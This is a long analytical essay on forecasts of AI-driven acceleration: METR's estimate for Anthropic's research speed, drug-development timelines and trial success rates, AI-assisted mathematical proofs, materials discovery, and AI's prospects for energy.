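METR's November 2026 report is the best outside evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

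The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

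METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though it says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build models, was not the cause. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up. Better training methods matter too. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Those models have improved two to three times as fast as others. Much of that gain may have come from a good human idea, and so would have happened without AI doing any research.

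Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model report far larger effects. They said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. If that were true of the whole research process, progress should have sped up by much more than a factor of two. People may be overestimating the help they get, or they may be writing code faster while experiments and decisions take as long as before. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to allow for this in a 2026 analysis. Kwa started from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and calculated that researchers' output had more than doubled. His METR colleagues disagree about the assumptions.

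Direct experiments have become difficult to run. METR (2026) paid 57 software developers $50 an hour and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task they planned to do, but the wide use of AI made its effect harder to measure.

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help competitors. The company was also about to sell shares to the public, and evidence of rapid progress appeals to investors. The finding still carries more weight than a company announcement would, because METR did the analysis and was free to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence.

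AI has done worse in tests of whether it can do research alone. In July 2026 one group of researchers reported that AI agents could do the engineering in AI research but struggled with other critical parts of a project. The group found five kinds of failure in the agents' logs, and found the same five when it repeated the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

METR found a similar weakness in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended work to METR's tests. Scores on tasks that a computer can check kept rising exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR's staff judged none of the models' new AI evaluations useful, and the models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

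AI is better at carrying out known procedures. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol handled the last stage of training a smaller model, Luna, after receiving a rather vague instruction. This fits METR's finding that AI sped up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people.

### Do test scores overstate real work?

The strongest recent evidence for the sceptics comes from OpenAI's and Google's own data on the tasks their staff give to AI, which Ramez Naam analysed in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. AI succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes long at Google. Estimates based on test scores were 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

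METR had expected a gap because an expert who knows a project well can do in minutes what takes a newcomer hours, so a task that METR counts as long may count as short inside a company. Researchers estimated that this could account for a factor of up to ten, which is less than the gap Naam found.

A constant 33-fold gap amounts to five doublings, so it would delay the dates in the middle row of the table by only 21 months. Naam's more serious claim is that real task lengths are growing much more slowly than forecast, so the gap keeps widening. But his comparison covers only June to October 2026, and staff may hand over harder work as the models improve, which would hold the success rate down. A few more months of data from OpenAI would show whether the slower growth lasts, and Anthropic could settle much of the argument by publishing the same figures.

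### Missing abilities

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two researchers at Epoch AI, disagreed in 2025 about whether more computing power would fix AI's remaining weaknesses. Barnett expected economic growth above 5 percent a year, the marker they both used, around 2035 to 2040, while Erdil expected it around 2055 to 2060.

Barnett pointed out that AI had mastered games, language and mathematics in quick succession once developers used enough computing power. He thought perhaps one or two big problems remained, such as acting reliably over many steps, and that large-scale practice by trial and error could solve them.

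Erdil expected researchers to find a new problem behind each one they solved. He also doubted that developers could repeat the past decade's billionfold increase in computing power. His main evidence was that models able to recall obscure theorems failed at simple planning. In one puzzle, a password is hidden in one of ten files, opening a file costs $1, and finding the password pays $3. A person who works out the odds declines to play, but the models kept opening files and lost money.

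Erdil had already moved part of the way towards Barnett's shorter forecast. He had expected AI to take twice as long as it did to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he had cut his estimate for AI that can do any remote job from about 40 years to about 30. Barnett asked why Erdil did not adopt the shorter forecast, given that he had repeatedly moved towards it. Erdil replied that AI had progressed faster than he expected in mathematics but not in planning and common sense.

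Learning on the job remains one of the main gaps because models still lack lasting memory, an ability on which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero. Written notes may partly make up for this, and Astra can already learn an unfamiliar game within a single session, but neither shows that a model could keep getting better at a job over a year.

### The record of past predictions

People have predicted AGI too early for 60 years. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. That year the mathematician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before 2000. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though Minsky disputed the quotation.

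These failures are good reason to distrust confident dates, but they are weaker evidence against today's extrapolations. Simon and Good had no measured trend to extend, and their machines could not do even a minute of general office work. Forecasts since 2022 have also erred in the opposite direction, as Cotra's did and as the 13-year move in the survey median suggests.

Several of the sceptics' specific predictions have proved wrong. AI reached the Olympiad standard years earlier than Erdil forecast and has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, so difficult mathematics is no longer a limit. It also learns new puzzle games quickly, which many people had expected to remain hard. The sceptics' predictions have held up better on work that can't be checked automatically. In late 2026 AI still fails on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and it is worse than people at choosing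 what to research and judging the quality of the results.

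## Could AI compress decades of medical progress into a few years?

Accelerationists make their most specific promises about medicine. Amodei (2024) gives the fullest version in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, predicting that powerful AI, the term he prefers to AGI, would give biology and medicine 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. That period starts once such AI exists. In January 2026, Amodei's shortest estimate for its arrival was one to two years, which would put the end of the period between 2032 and 2038.

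Amodei expects that by then doctors will prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's disease and cure most genetic disease. He thinks cancer deaths and new cases could fall by 95 percent or more, and that people might live to about 150. He admits that he has no rigorous method for this list and is guessing at what scientists would achieve in a century without AI.

Some of the medical gains Amodei thinks possible within ten years would take more than a century at past rates. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades. At that pace, they would drop 87 percent in a century, and a 95 percent drop would take about 148 years. To drop 95 percent in ten years, they would have to fall by 26 percent a year. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, but mostly because fewer children died. Amodei acknowledges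 that slowing ageing is a different problem, and that nobody could confirm a doubled lifespan within ten years.

### Where more intelligence would help

Amodei asks how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, much as an economist asks what one more worker would add. An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots, and he lists several things that could similarly limit a very intelligent AI. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and experiments often have to be done one after another. Some data does not exist, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and human habits slow progress, and physics sets absolute limits.

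Amodei still expects a large speed-up, because he estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He believes AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because researchers would still need several rounds of experiments.

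Readers on the forum LessWrong made the opposite objection in the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*. They asked why AI would stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for a decade. Amodei's answer is that smarter AI would bring diminishing returns, because other factors would limit the pace of progress.

Amodei's evidence has weaknesses. Scientists who make repeated discoveries often have better laboratories and more money as well as more skill. CRISPR looks overdue only in hindsight, and nobody counts the equally promising ideas that led nowhere. Still, its 25-year delay shows that a field can be held up by the lack of an idea rather than the lack of an experiment. Amodei's next claim, that treatments mostly follow from the discoveries, is a larger problem because every treatment has to go through human trials.

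### A drug's path from idea to approval

Researchers usually begin with a target, such as a protein involved in a disease, and look for a molecule that acts on it. They test the molecule in cells and animals. Phase I trials then mainly test whether it is safe in a small number of people, Phase II trials test whether it works in patients, and Phase III trials test whether it works in a large group. Regulators review the results.

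*AI in Drug Discovery*, a review article, puts the time from target to Phase I at three to six years. The human stages took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Taking the middle of the first range:

4.5 years of research + 10 years of clinical development = 14.5 years

If AI cut the research time to zero, 10 years would remain, and the drug would arrive 1.45 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require the whole path to take about 17 months. Amodei's 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives a shorter figure of seven to eight years for the regulatory pipeline, but that is still much longer than 17 months.

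This sum leaves out the decades of biological research that may come before anyone identifies the target, the stage Amodei expects AI to shorten most. But new knowledge must still be turned into a drug, and at the 2025 pace, a candidate that entered trials on the day powerful AI arrived would reach patients only at the end of his ten-year window.

Most candidates never get there. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, analysed 10,954 drug programmes from 2014 to 2023 for the data company Citeline. The chance of reaching the market is the product of the chances of passing each stage:

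0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 ≈ 0.067

So about one candidate in 15 succeeds. For cancer drugs, 4.7 percent do. The table shows how the overall success rate would change if AI raised the pass rates. The second and third rows use rates that studies have reported for AI-focused companies, and the last row is hypothetical.

| | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III | Review | Approved | Chance that at least one of five candidates succeeds |
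|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, 2014–2023 | 47.3% | 28% | 55% | 91.8% | 6.7% | 29% |
| Better Phase I | 75% | 28% | 55% | 91.8% | 10.6% | 43% |
| Better Phases I and II | 75% | 45% | 55% | 91.8% | 17.0% | 61% |
| 80 percent in every phase | 80% | 80% | 80% | 91.8% | 47.0% | 96% |

Faster research brings each successful drug forward by a few years, a one-time gain, while a higher success rate means that more diseases get a drug at all. With five candidates for a disease, the chance of at least one approval rises from 29 percent in the first row to 96 percent in the last. The calculation assumes that the candidates succeed or fail independently, which overstates the chance of an approval because drugs for the same disease often rely on the same mistaken idea about its cause.

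More successes also mean more large trials. Of every 100 candidates, 13 reach Phase III today, but 64 would in the last row's scenario. Companies would have to recruit enough patients to test nearly five times as many candidates in Phase III, or start with fewer candidates.

### AI-designed drugs in human trials

Amodei conceded in 2026 that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, a Transformer article that quotes him, found no drug on the market that anyone had labelled AI-discovered.

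Early Phase I results for AI-discovered drugs are good. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase I by the end of 2023 succeeded, a rate of 88 percent, compared with a historical rate of 40 to 65 percent. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports a 75 percent success rate for small companies using AI, well above that of similar companies not using it.

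Phase II results are less clear. The molecules in the earlier study passed about 40 percent of the time, and Roland found no difference between companies with and without AI. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reported a 45 percent success rate, compared with 29 percent for the industry. But the samples are small. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites only ten completed trials by AI-focused companies, and four successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

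*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that Phase I depends largely on the molecule, which AI seems to design well, while Phase II depends on whether the chosen target really drives the disease. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection from the researcher Andreas Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and supply much of the data themselves.

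A high Phase I pass rate can also reflect an easier test. Over 75 percent of the industry's drugs passed Phase I in 2006–08. Chancellor attributes the later fall partly to companies using Phase I to look for signs that a drug works and dropping weak ones early. If AI companies were merely letting weak drugs through, their Phase II pass rate should be lower than everyone else's, but Roland found that it was not.

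The most advanced test of AI-led discovery is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) reports that the company had a candidate within 18 months, compared with three to four years by traditional methods. Its Phase IIa trial assigned 71 patients at 21 Chinese sites to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements* reported the first figures, in which patients on 60 mg once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while the placebo group declined. Each group had only about 18 patients.

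A Phase III trial of rentosertib, with 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment, began in September 2026 and is expected to run until the end of 2029, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). The drug entered Phase I in 2021, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, so it will have spent about eight years in human testing after a year and a half of design. Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, has a commercial interest in claiming that AI-developed drugs succeed more often, but he told City News Service that they had not yet shown a higher clinical success rate because too few had finished late-stage trials.

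Small trials can easily produce large percentages. In October 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a 40 percent response rate for its cancer drug ISM6331 among mesothelioma patients at the highest dose, or two of five patients. Across all doses, tumours responded in four of 22 patients. Any response is encouraging because these patients had already been through several treatments, but the trial has no comparison group.

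Other AI companies have had failures. Recursion reported limited benefit from its drug REC-994, and Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that the approach did not work well. Drugmakers remain cautious. Singh notes that in several partnerships with headline values above $5 billion, they paid only 2 percent upfront and tied the rest to later success.

### Screening, treatment advice and protein design

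AI is already better established in detecting disease than in curing it. Some of the strongest evidence comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast-cancer screening with or without AI. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists working without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut reading workload by 44 percent. Finding more cancers may not save more lives, since some might never have caused harm. The number of cancers found between screenings is a better sign of benefit, and it was 12 percent lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

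Such tools could do a lot of good without any new discovery. Trey Ideker, a cancer researcher at the University of California, San Diego, told Fortune (2025) that by the early 2030s nearly every patient could receive the best existing therapy for their tumour. He imagines AI as an adviser that has read every trial result, and says it is arriving "at a moderate pace". This would greatly improve care by bringing today's medicine to more people, but Amodei's prediction requires medicine that nobody has yet invented.

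Protein design is closer to invention. Amodei counts AlphaProteo, a specialised Google DeepMind model that designs new proteins, among the breakthroughs that have made biologists less sceptical of AI. Many drugs work by binding to a protein, so such models could shorten the search for drug candidates. That would save time only in the research stage, which the earlier calculation already assumed would take no time.

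Doctors have at least once given a patient an AI-designed treatment outside the usual trials. Radical Numerics, a San Francisco company, used AI to redesign viruses that kill bacteria. US regulators allowed doctors to give them, as compassionate use, to someone whose infection had resisted antibiotics and every available virus of this kind. In the laboratory, 69.9 percent of one group of designs worked as viruses, compared with 4.8 percent of random variants. The company has not disclosed what happened to the patient, according to TechRadar's *A human subject has been injected with an AI-designed virus* (2026).

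### What biologists doubt

Amodei treats AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as proof that AI can solve problems that scientists could not solve for decades. Transformer's article argues that AlphaFold succeeded because its problem was unusually well suited to AI. Biologists had spent about 50 years building a large, standardised collection of protein structures, the program had to produce only a shape, and scientists could check the answer. No such collection exists for cancer, which is more than 200 diseases, and a treatment might be a pill, a vaccine or a living cell.

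Much of the missing data is hard to collect. Measuring what is inside a tumour cell kills it, so researchers cannot watch the same cell evolve. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe says that drug companies have a lot of old data but do not know whether anyone can clean it up. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, points out that nobody can speed up a study of how long a primate lives. He also thinks robots still struggle with laboratory work that depends on small decisions and a delicate touch.

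The chemist and Nobel laureate Michael Levitt told City News Service that scientists have good computer models of atoms, electrons and proteins, but not of patients. This would explain why AI does well in Phase I trials but is still unproven in Phase II.

Better tools for finding molecules have not been enough by themselves to make drug research more productive. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. Over the same period, biologists gained gene sequencing, fast computers and machines that test thousands of molecules a day.

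Amodei replies that critics think of AI as a way to analyse data, while he means a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs laboratory staff and invents new measuring methods. Such a system would collect the missing data itself. This answers Lowe's objection better than Kimmel's, because even a brilliant scientist who chooses better experiments cannot make an animal age faster. Fidji Simo, a cofounder of Chronicle Bio, told Amodei that he was right about the need to deliver cures but that smarter models alone would not be enough, as Benzinga's *ChronicleBio Cofounder Fidji Simo Says AI Could Transform Disease Treatment* reported.

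### Can trials be made shorter?

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A small benefit is hard to tell from chance, so companies need many patients. A standard approximation gives the number required in each of two groups:

patients per group ≈ 16 × (σ ÷ δ)²

Here σ measures how much outcomes vary between patients and δ is the average difference the drug makes. If the drug shifts the outcome by a quarter of σ, each group needs about 256 people. Doubling the effect cuts that to 64, and doubling it again to 16. Regulators also move faster when a drug clearly works, as with the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which they approved in nine months. Amodei thinks very effective drugs could go from start to finish in about one year.

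Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, told Transformer that this does not remove the wait for trial results. A trial that measures whether patients stay free of cancer for five years takes five years, however good the drug is. The COVID-19 trials could finish quickly because infections were common and happened within weeks. Trials for Alzheimer's disease and ageing take much longer because both progress slowly.

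Teslo and Amodei both want trials to use more surrogate endpoints, early measurements (such as the level of a substance in the blood) that predict a later outcome. Amodei also wants regulators to prepare standards for AI predictions of toxicity and for synthetic control arms, which replace some placebo patients with data on people outside the trial. They disagree about early trials. Teslo wants more of them, run faster, while Amodei wants regulators to demand less from them.

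Surrogates must themselves be validated in human trials, which run at today's speed. Insilico, for example, used six "ageing clocks", models that estimate biological age from proteins, to reanalyse blood from 42 patients in the rentosertib trial. Patients on the drug appeared 2.6 to 6.2 years younger, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Generated Drug Shows Early Signs Of Slowing Aging*. Scientists disagree about whether such clocks predict how long anyone will live, and only long studies can settle the question.

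Simulated trials could help sooner by stopping weak drugs before they reach patients. In July 2026, the Danish start-up BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its predictions for several major trials whose results were not yet known, and by October it had five of six right, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. It correctly predicted that a Novartis drug for muscular dystrophy would fail, but wrongly expected the company's heart drug pelacarsen to succeed. Coin tosses would get at least five of six right about 11 percent of the time, so the record is promising but short. If such predictions prove reliable, they would raise the success rate without making any drug better, because companies would test fewer bad ones.

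Human trials have recently become slower. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that the gaps between trials grew by three months in 2025. Recruiting patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials. If all three phases take that long to fill, instant recruitment would save about four years and leave about six. AI could save some of this time by finding suitable patients and preparing the next trial's paperwork, without a breakthrough in biology or lower regulatory standards.

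## Could AI speed up all of science and make energy abundant?

So far AI has achieved most in fields where results are easiest to check. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a finished proof, so an AI system can try thousands of arguments in turn and find out whether each one works. Medicine moves slowly because doctors have to wait and see what a drug does to patients. Chemistry, materials science and physics lie in between. Software can calculate a lot about a substance in advance, but someone still has to make and measure it to find out whether the calculation was right.

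### Mathematics in 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that the zeta function, which is closely tied to how prime numbers are spread out, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is ½. Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks to prove it. Their proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each logical step. Within a day of its release, members of the Lean community confirmed that all the files compiled, that the theorem proved was the Riemann hypothesis, and that the proof needed no extra assumptions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

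On 23 November Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The proofs concern the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square grid of numbers using almost the same formula. There is a method for calculating the determinant in which the number of additions and multiplications grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size. The proofs show that no such method exists for the permanent.

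A day later OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Multiplying two very large n-by-n grids of numbers therefore takes about n²·²⁵ operations, and no method can do fundamentally better. The school method takes about n³. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, as Andreas Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The exponent describes how the number of operations grows for enormous grids, so the new method may never speed up an ordinary calculation.

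These are among hundreds of long-standing problems that mathematicians have solved with AI since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). The safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the same methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". He added that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

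Even if Yudkowsky is right, testing takes far longer outside mathematics. A computer checked 17 million lines in a day, but nobody can learn in a day whether a solar panel will last 25 years. In September OpenAI also solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations engineers use for flowing air and water always have well-behaved solutions, but engineers cannot design a better turbine from the answer alone.

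### AI-discovered materials

In 2023, Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, its program for predicting new crystals, had proposed 2.2 million of them and rated about 380,000 as stable. *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026) still equates this with roughly 800 years of manual discovery. But the predictions came from calculations, and nobody had made most of the crystals. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the materials scientists Cheetham and Seshadri found little evidence that the predictions were at once new, credible and useful.

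The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, tried to close that gap. Robots mix and heat powders, an X-ray machine examines the product, and software chooses the next recipe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis* reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Critics doubted the identifications. According to the science magazine Helix, a laboratory can recognise a crystal by how it scatters X-rays, but a mixture of two known crystals can produce a pattern that looks new. The A-Lab researchers checked the patterns by hand and found that the software had misidentified 12 percent.

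In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published *Author Correction*, which acknowledged the concerns about both identification and novelty. The corrected record has 36 compounds from 57 targets, a success rate of 63 percent instead of 71, and four more that remain inconclusive. "New" now means only that the compounds were new to the software that predicted them. The correction seriously weakens the claim of discovery, but it weakens the claim of automation much less, because the robots still made about two of their target compounds a day.

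AI has also helped find two superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. Machine learning picked out the compounds as promising, researchers checked them with more conventional calculations, and a team at Rice University made them and confirmed that they superconduct. They work only below about 0.8 and 0.95 degrees above absolute zero, according to Chip.pl's *Naukowcy mają się cieszyć, czy bać?* (2026), so they are not practical for power cables.

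A Swedish-led team had more practical success with MXenes, layered materials a few atoms thick that might store energy or purify water. Scientists first described them as a family in 2011. 中村 (2026), in *新材料の手がかりは、古い記録に*, reports that the team trained AI to recognise their structure and searched old databases, finding 33 candidates that chemists had made but never recognised as MXenes. The team then made seven multilayered MXenes and 11 new ones containing rare-earth elements, using a reaction that supplies its own heat and takes minutes. The team still has to show that the materials work well in products and that factories can make them reliably.

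AI models are weaker at inventing types of crystal that do not resemble known ones. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight*, used ordinary laboratory work to find a new structure in a compound of gadolinium, nickel and tin. When they gave two leading AI models the chemical formulas of this compound and a close relative, neither model produced the right structure. A standard physics calculation did rate it as more stable than the structure chemists had previously assumed for this family, so software could have identified it as the better candidate. Part of the problem is the data, because an older laboratory error about a related compound had spread into a major database, and from there into predictions for the whole family.

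In November, Discovered Materials, a San Francisco start-up, announced $1 million in prizes for solving five open problems in materials science. Fernholz reports in *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems* that the company first gave the problems to frontier models, which made little headway after several days on each. Co-founder Advaith Sridhar said that materials science problems are harder to specify than mathematical ones, which have a yes-or-no answer. He still expects to find industrially useful materials within a year, though this prediction also helps a young company attract customers.

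Automated laboratories could provide some of the missing experiments. Radical AI, whose chief scientist Gerbrand Ceder helped run the A-Lab, can make and examine more than 25 alloys a day, according to *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) suggests that AI and robots together may cut discovery times from years to days, but finds that most models that generate materials still produce physically impossible ones. More samples help only if the measurements are right, as the A-Lab dispute showed.

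### Have ideas become harder to find?

Even a large increase in research may produce less than expected. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared research effort with results in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Chipmakers have long doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but doing so took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research productivity, meaning growth per researcher, has halved about every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time just to keep growth constant. The fall in new drugs per billion dollars of research follows the same pattern.

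Suppose AI raised research effort tenfold at once and held it there, and suppose that productivity falls because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Then:

speed of progress after t years = 10 ÷ (1 + 10 × 0.053 × t)

Here 1 is today's speed, and 0.053 is the annual rate of decline that halves productivity every 13 years. Progress would start at ten times today's speed, drop to about five times after two years and to 1.6 times after ten. The decade would bring about 35 years of progress at today's pace.

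Keeping the tenfold speed would require research effort to double every 1.3 years. The number of AI researchers could conceivably grow that fast. The world's stock of specialised AI servers has grown 18-fold since 2020, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), doubling every 1.2 to 1.4 years, and each server has also become faster. Laboratories, furnaces and test reactors have not multiplied nearly as fast, so mathematics and software could keep up the pace much more easily than materials science.

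Bloom and colleagues measured what human researchers found, but AI may be able to use ideas that people overlooked. The MXenes had been in databases for years. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, said that OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, used many things that people had "toyed with" but never managed to put together. Nobody knows how many such combinations remain, or whether AI will use up the easy ones as quickly as people did.

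### What AI is supposed to do for energy

Sam Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that intelligence and energy would both become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Demis Hassabis told *Wired* the same year that AGI could bring "radical abundance", partly by finding new sources of energy. Andreessen makes a similar promise in his manifesto. All three have money or a company at stake. Altman has also invested in the fusion company Helion, and Google, which owns DeepMind, has agreed to buy power from a fusion plant that Commonwealth Fusion Systems has yet to build.

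Fusion reactors would release energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. Most designs use magnets to hold a plasma, an electrically charged gas, at more than 100 million degrees. AI has already helped control the plasma. In 2022 Google DeepMind and Swiss researchers trained a program to adjust the magnets of a working test reactor and hold the plasma in several shapes. In 2024 a Princeton-led team used AI to predict one kind of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead, early enough to avoid it.

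Fusion has other problems besides control. A power plant needs walls that survive years of neutron bombardment, a supply of the scarce fuel tritium, and equipment that runs almost without interruption. The fuel would cost little, but most of the price of fusion power would come from building the plant, as it does with solar and wind power.

Perovskites, a family of crystals, could make solar panels cheaper and smaller if someone found one that was stable and easy to manufacture. Researchers have made less than 0.01 percent of the possible versions, according to *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes widely used energy forecasts. AI is good at this kind of search. The IEA also estimates that AI could let existing power lines carry up to 175 gigawatts more, which is cheaper than building new ones.

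### From a design to a power station

A better material or reactor design has to go through several more steps before anyone can use its electricity.

| Step | What takes the time | What AI can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Find a material or design | Searching through millions of possibilities | Most of it, where good data exist |
| Test it in a laboratory | Making samples and watching them age | Some: robots work around the clock, but ageing tests take time |
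| Build a prototype | Engineering, failures and redesign | Some: simulation reduces the number of versions |
| Manufacture it | Building factories and cutting defects | Some: a large battery factory produces up to 10 billion data points a day |
| Get permits and finance | Official reviews, local objections, doubtful investors | Little beyond the paperwork |
| Build the plant | One to five years for most renewable projects | Little, until robots can do construction work |
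| Connect it to the grid | New power lines, which can take three to five times as long as the plant | Little, though AI can fit more power through existing lines |

Finding a new material by computer is less than half the work of innovation, according to the IEA. The agency found that technologies such as air conditioning, lithium-ion batteries and solar panels took more than 30 years on average to get from invention to first sale, and about 20 more to reach the mass market. If AI cut the first 30 years to zero, the process would still take about 20 years, which is two and a half times as fast.

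Those averages may be too pessimistic for today's inventions. Part of the delay was probably a wait for customers, and large technology companies are now so eager for electricity that they are signing contracts for plants that do not exist yet. A technology can also spread fast once it works and factories can make it in identical units. Solar output grew 35 percent a year from 2010 to 2024, rising from 30 terawatt-hours (TWh) to about 2,000. A fusion plant would be a much larger construction project than a solar panel, so its costs would probably fall more slowly.

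The IEA counted more than 150 notable energy innovations in 2025, including work on fusion, perovskite solar cells and batteries that use sodium instead of lithium. Few energy inventors rely on AI yet. Only about 1 percent of energy patents mention AI as part of the invention, and 2.3 percent of energy start-ups have a product based on it, compared with 7 percent of life sciences start-ups.

### How much electricity data centres use

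Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026). This includes ordinary internet services as well as AI. Use by AI-focused centres grew faster, by 50 percent. Data centres used 1.7 percent of the world's electricity, which totalled 28,600 TWh according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). They accounted for about a twelfth of that year's growth in demand.

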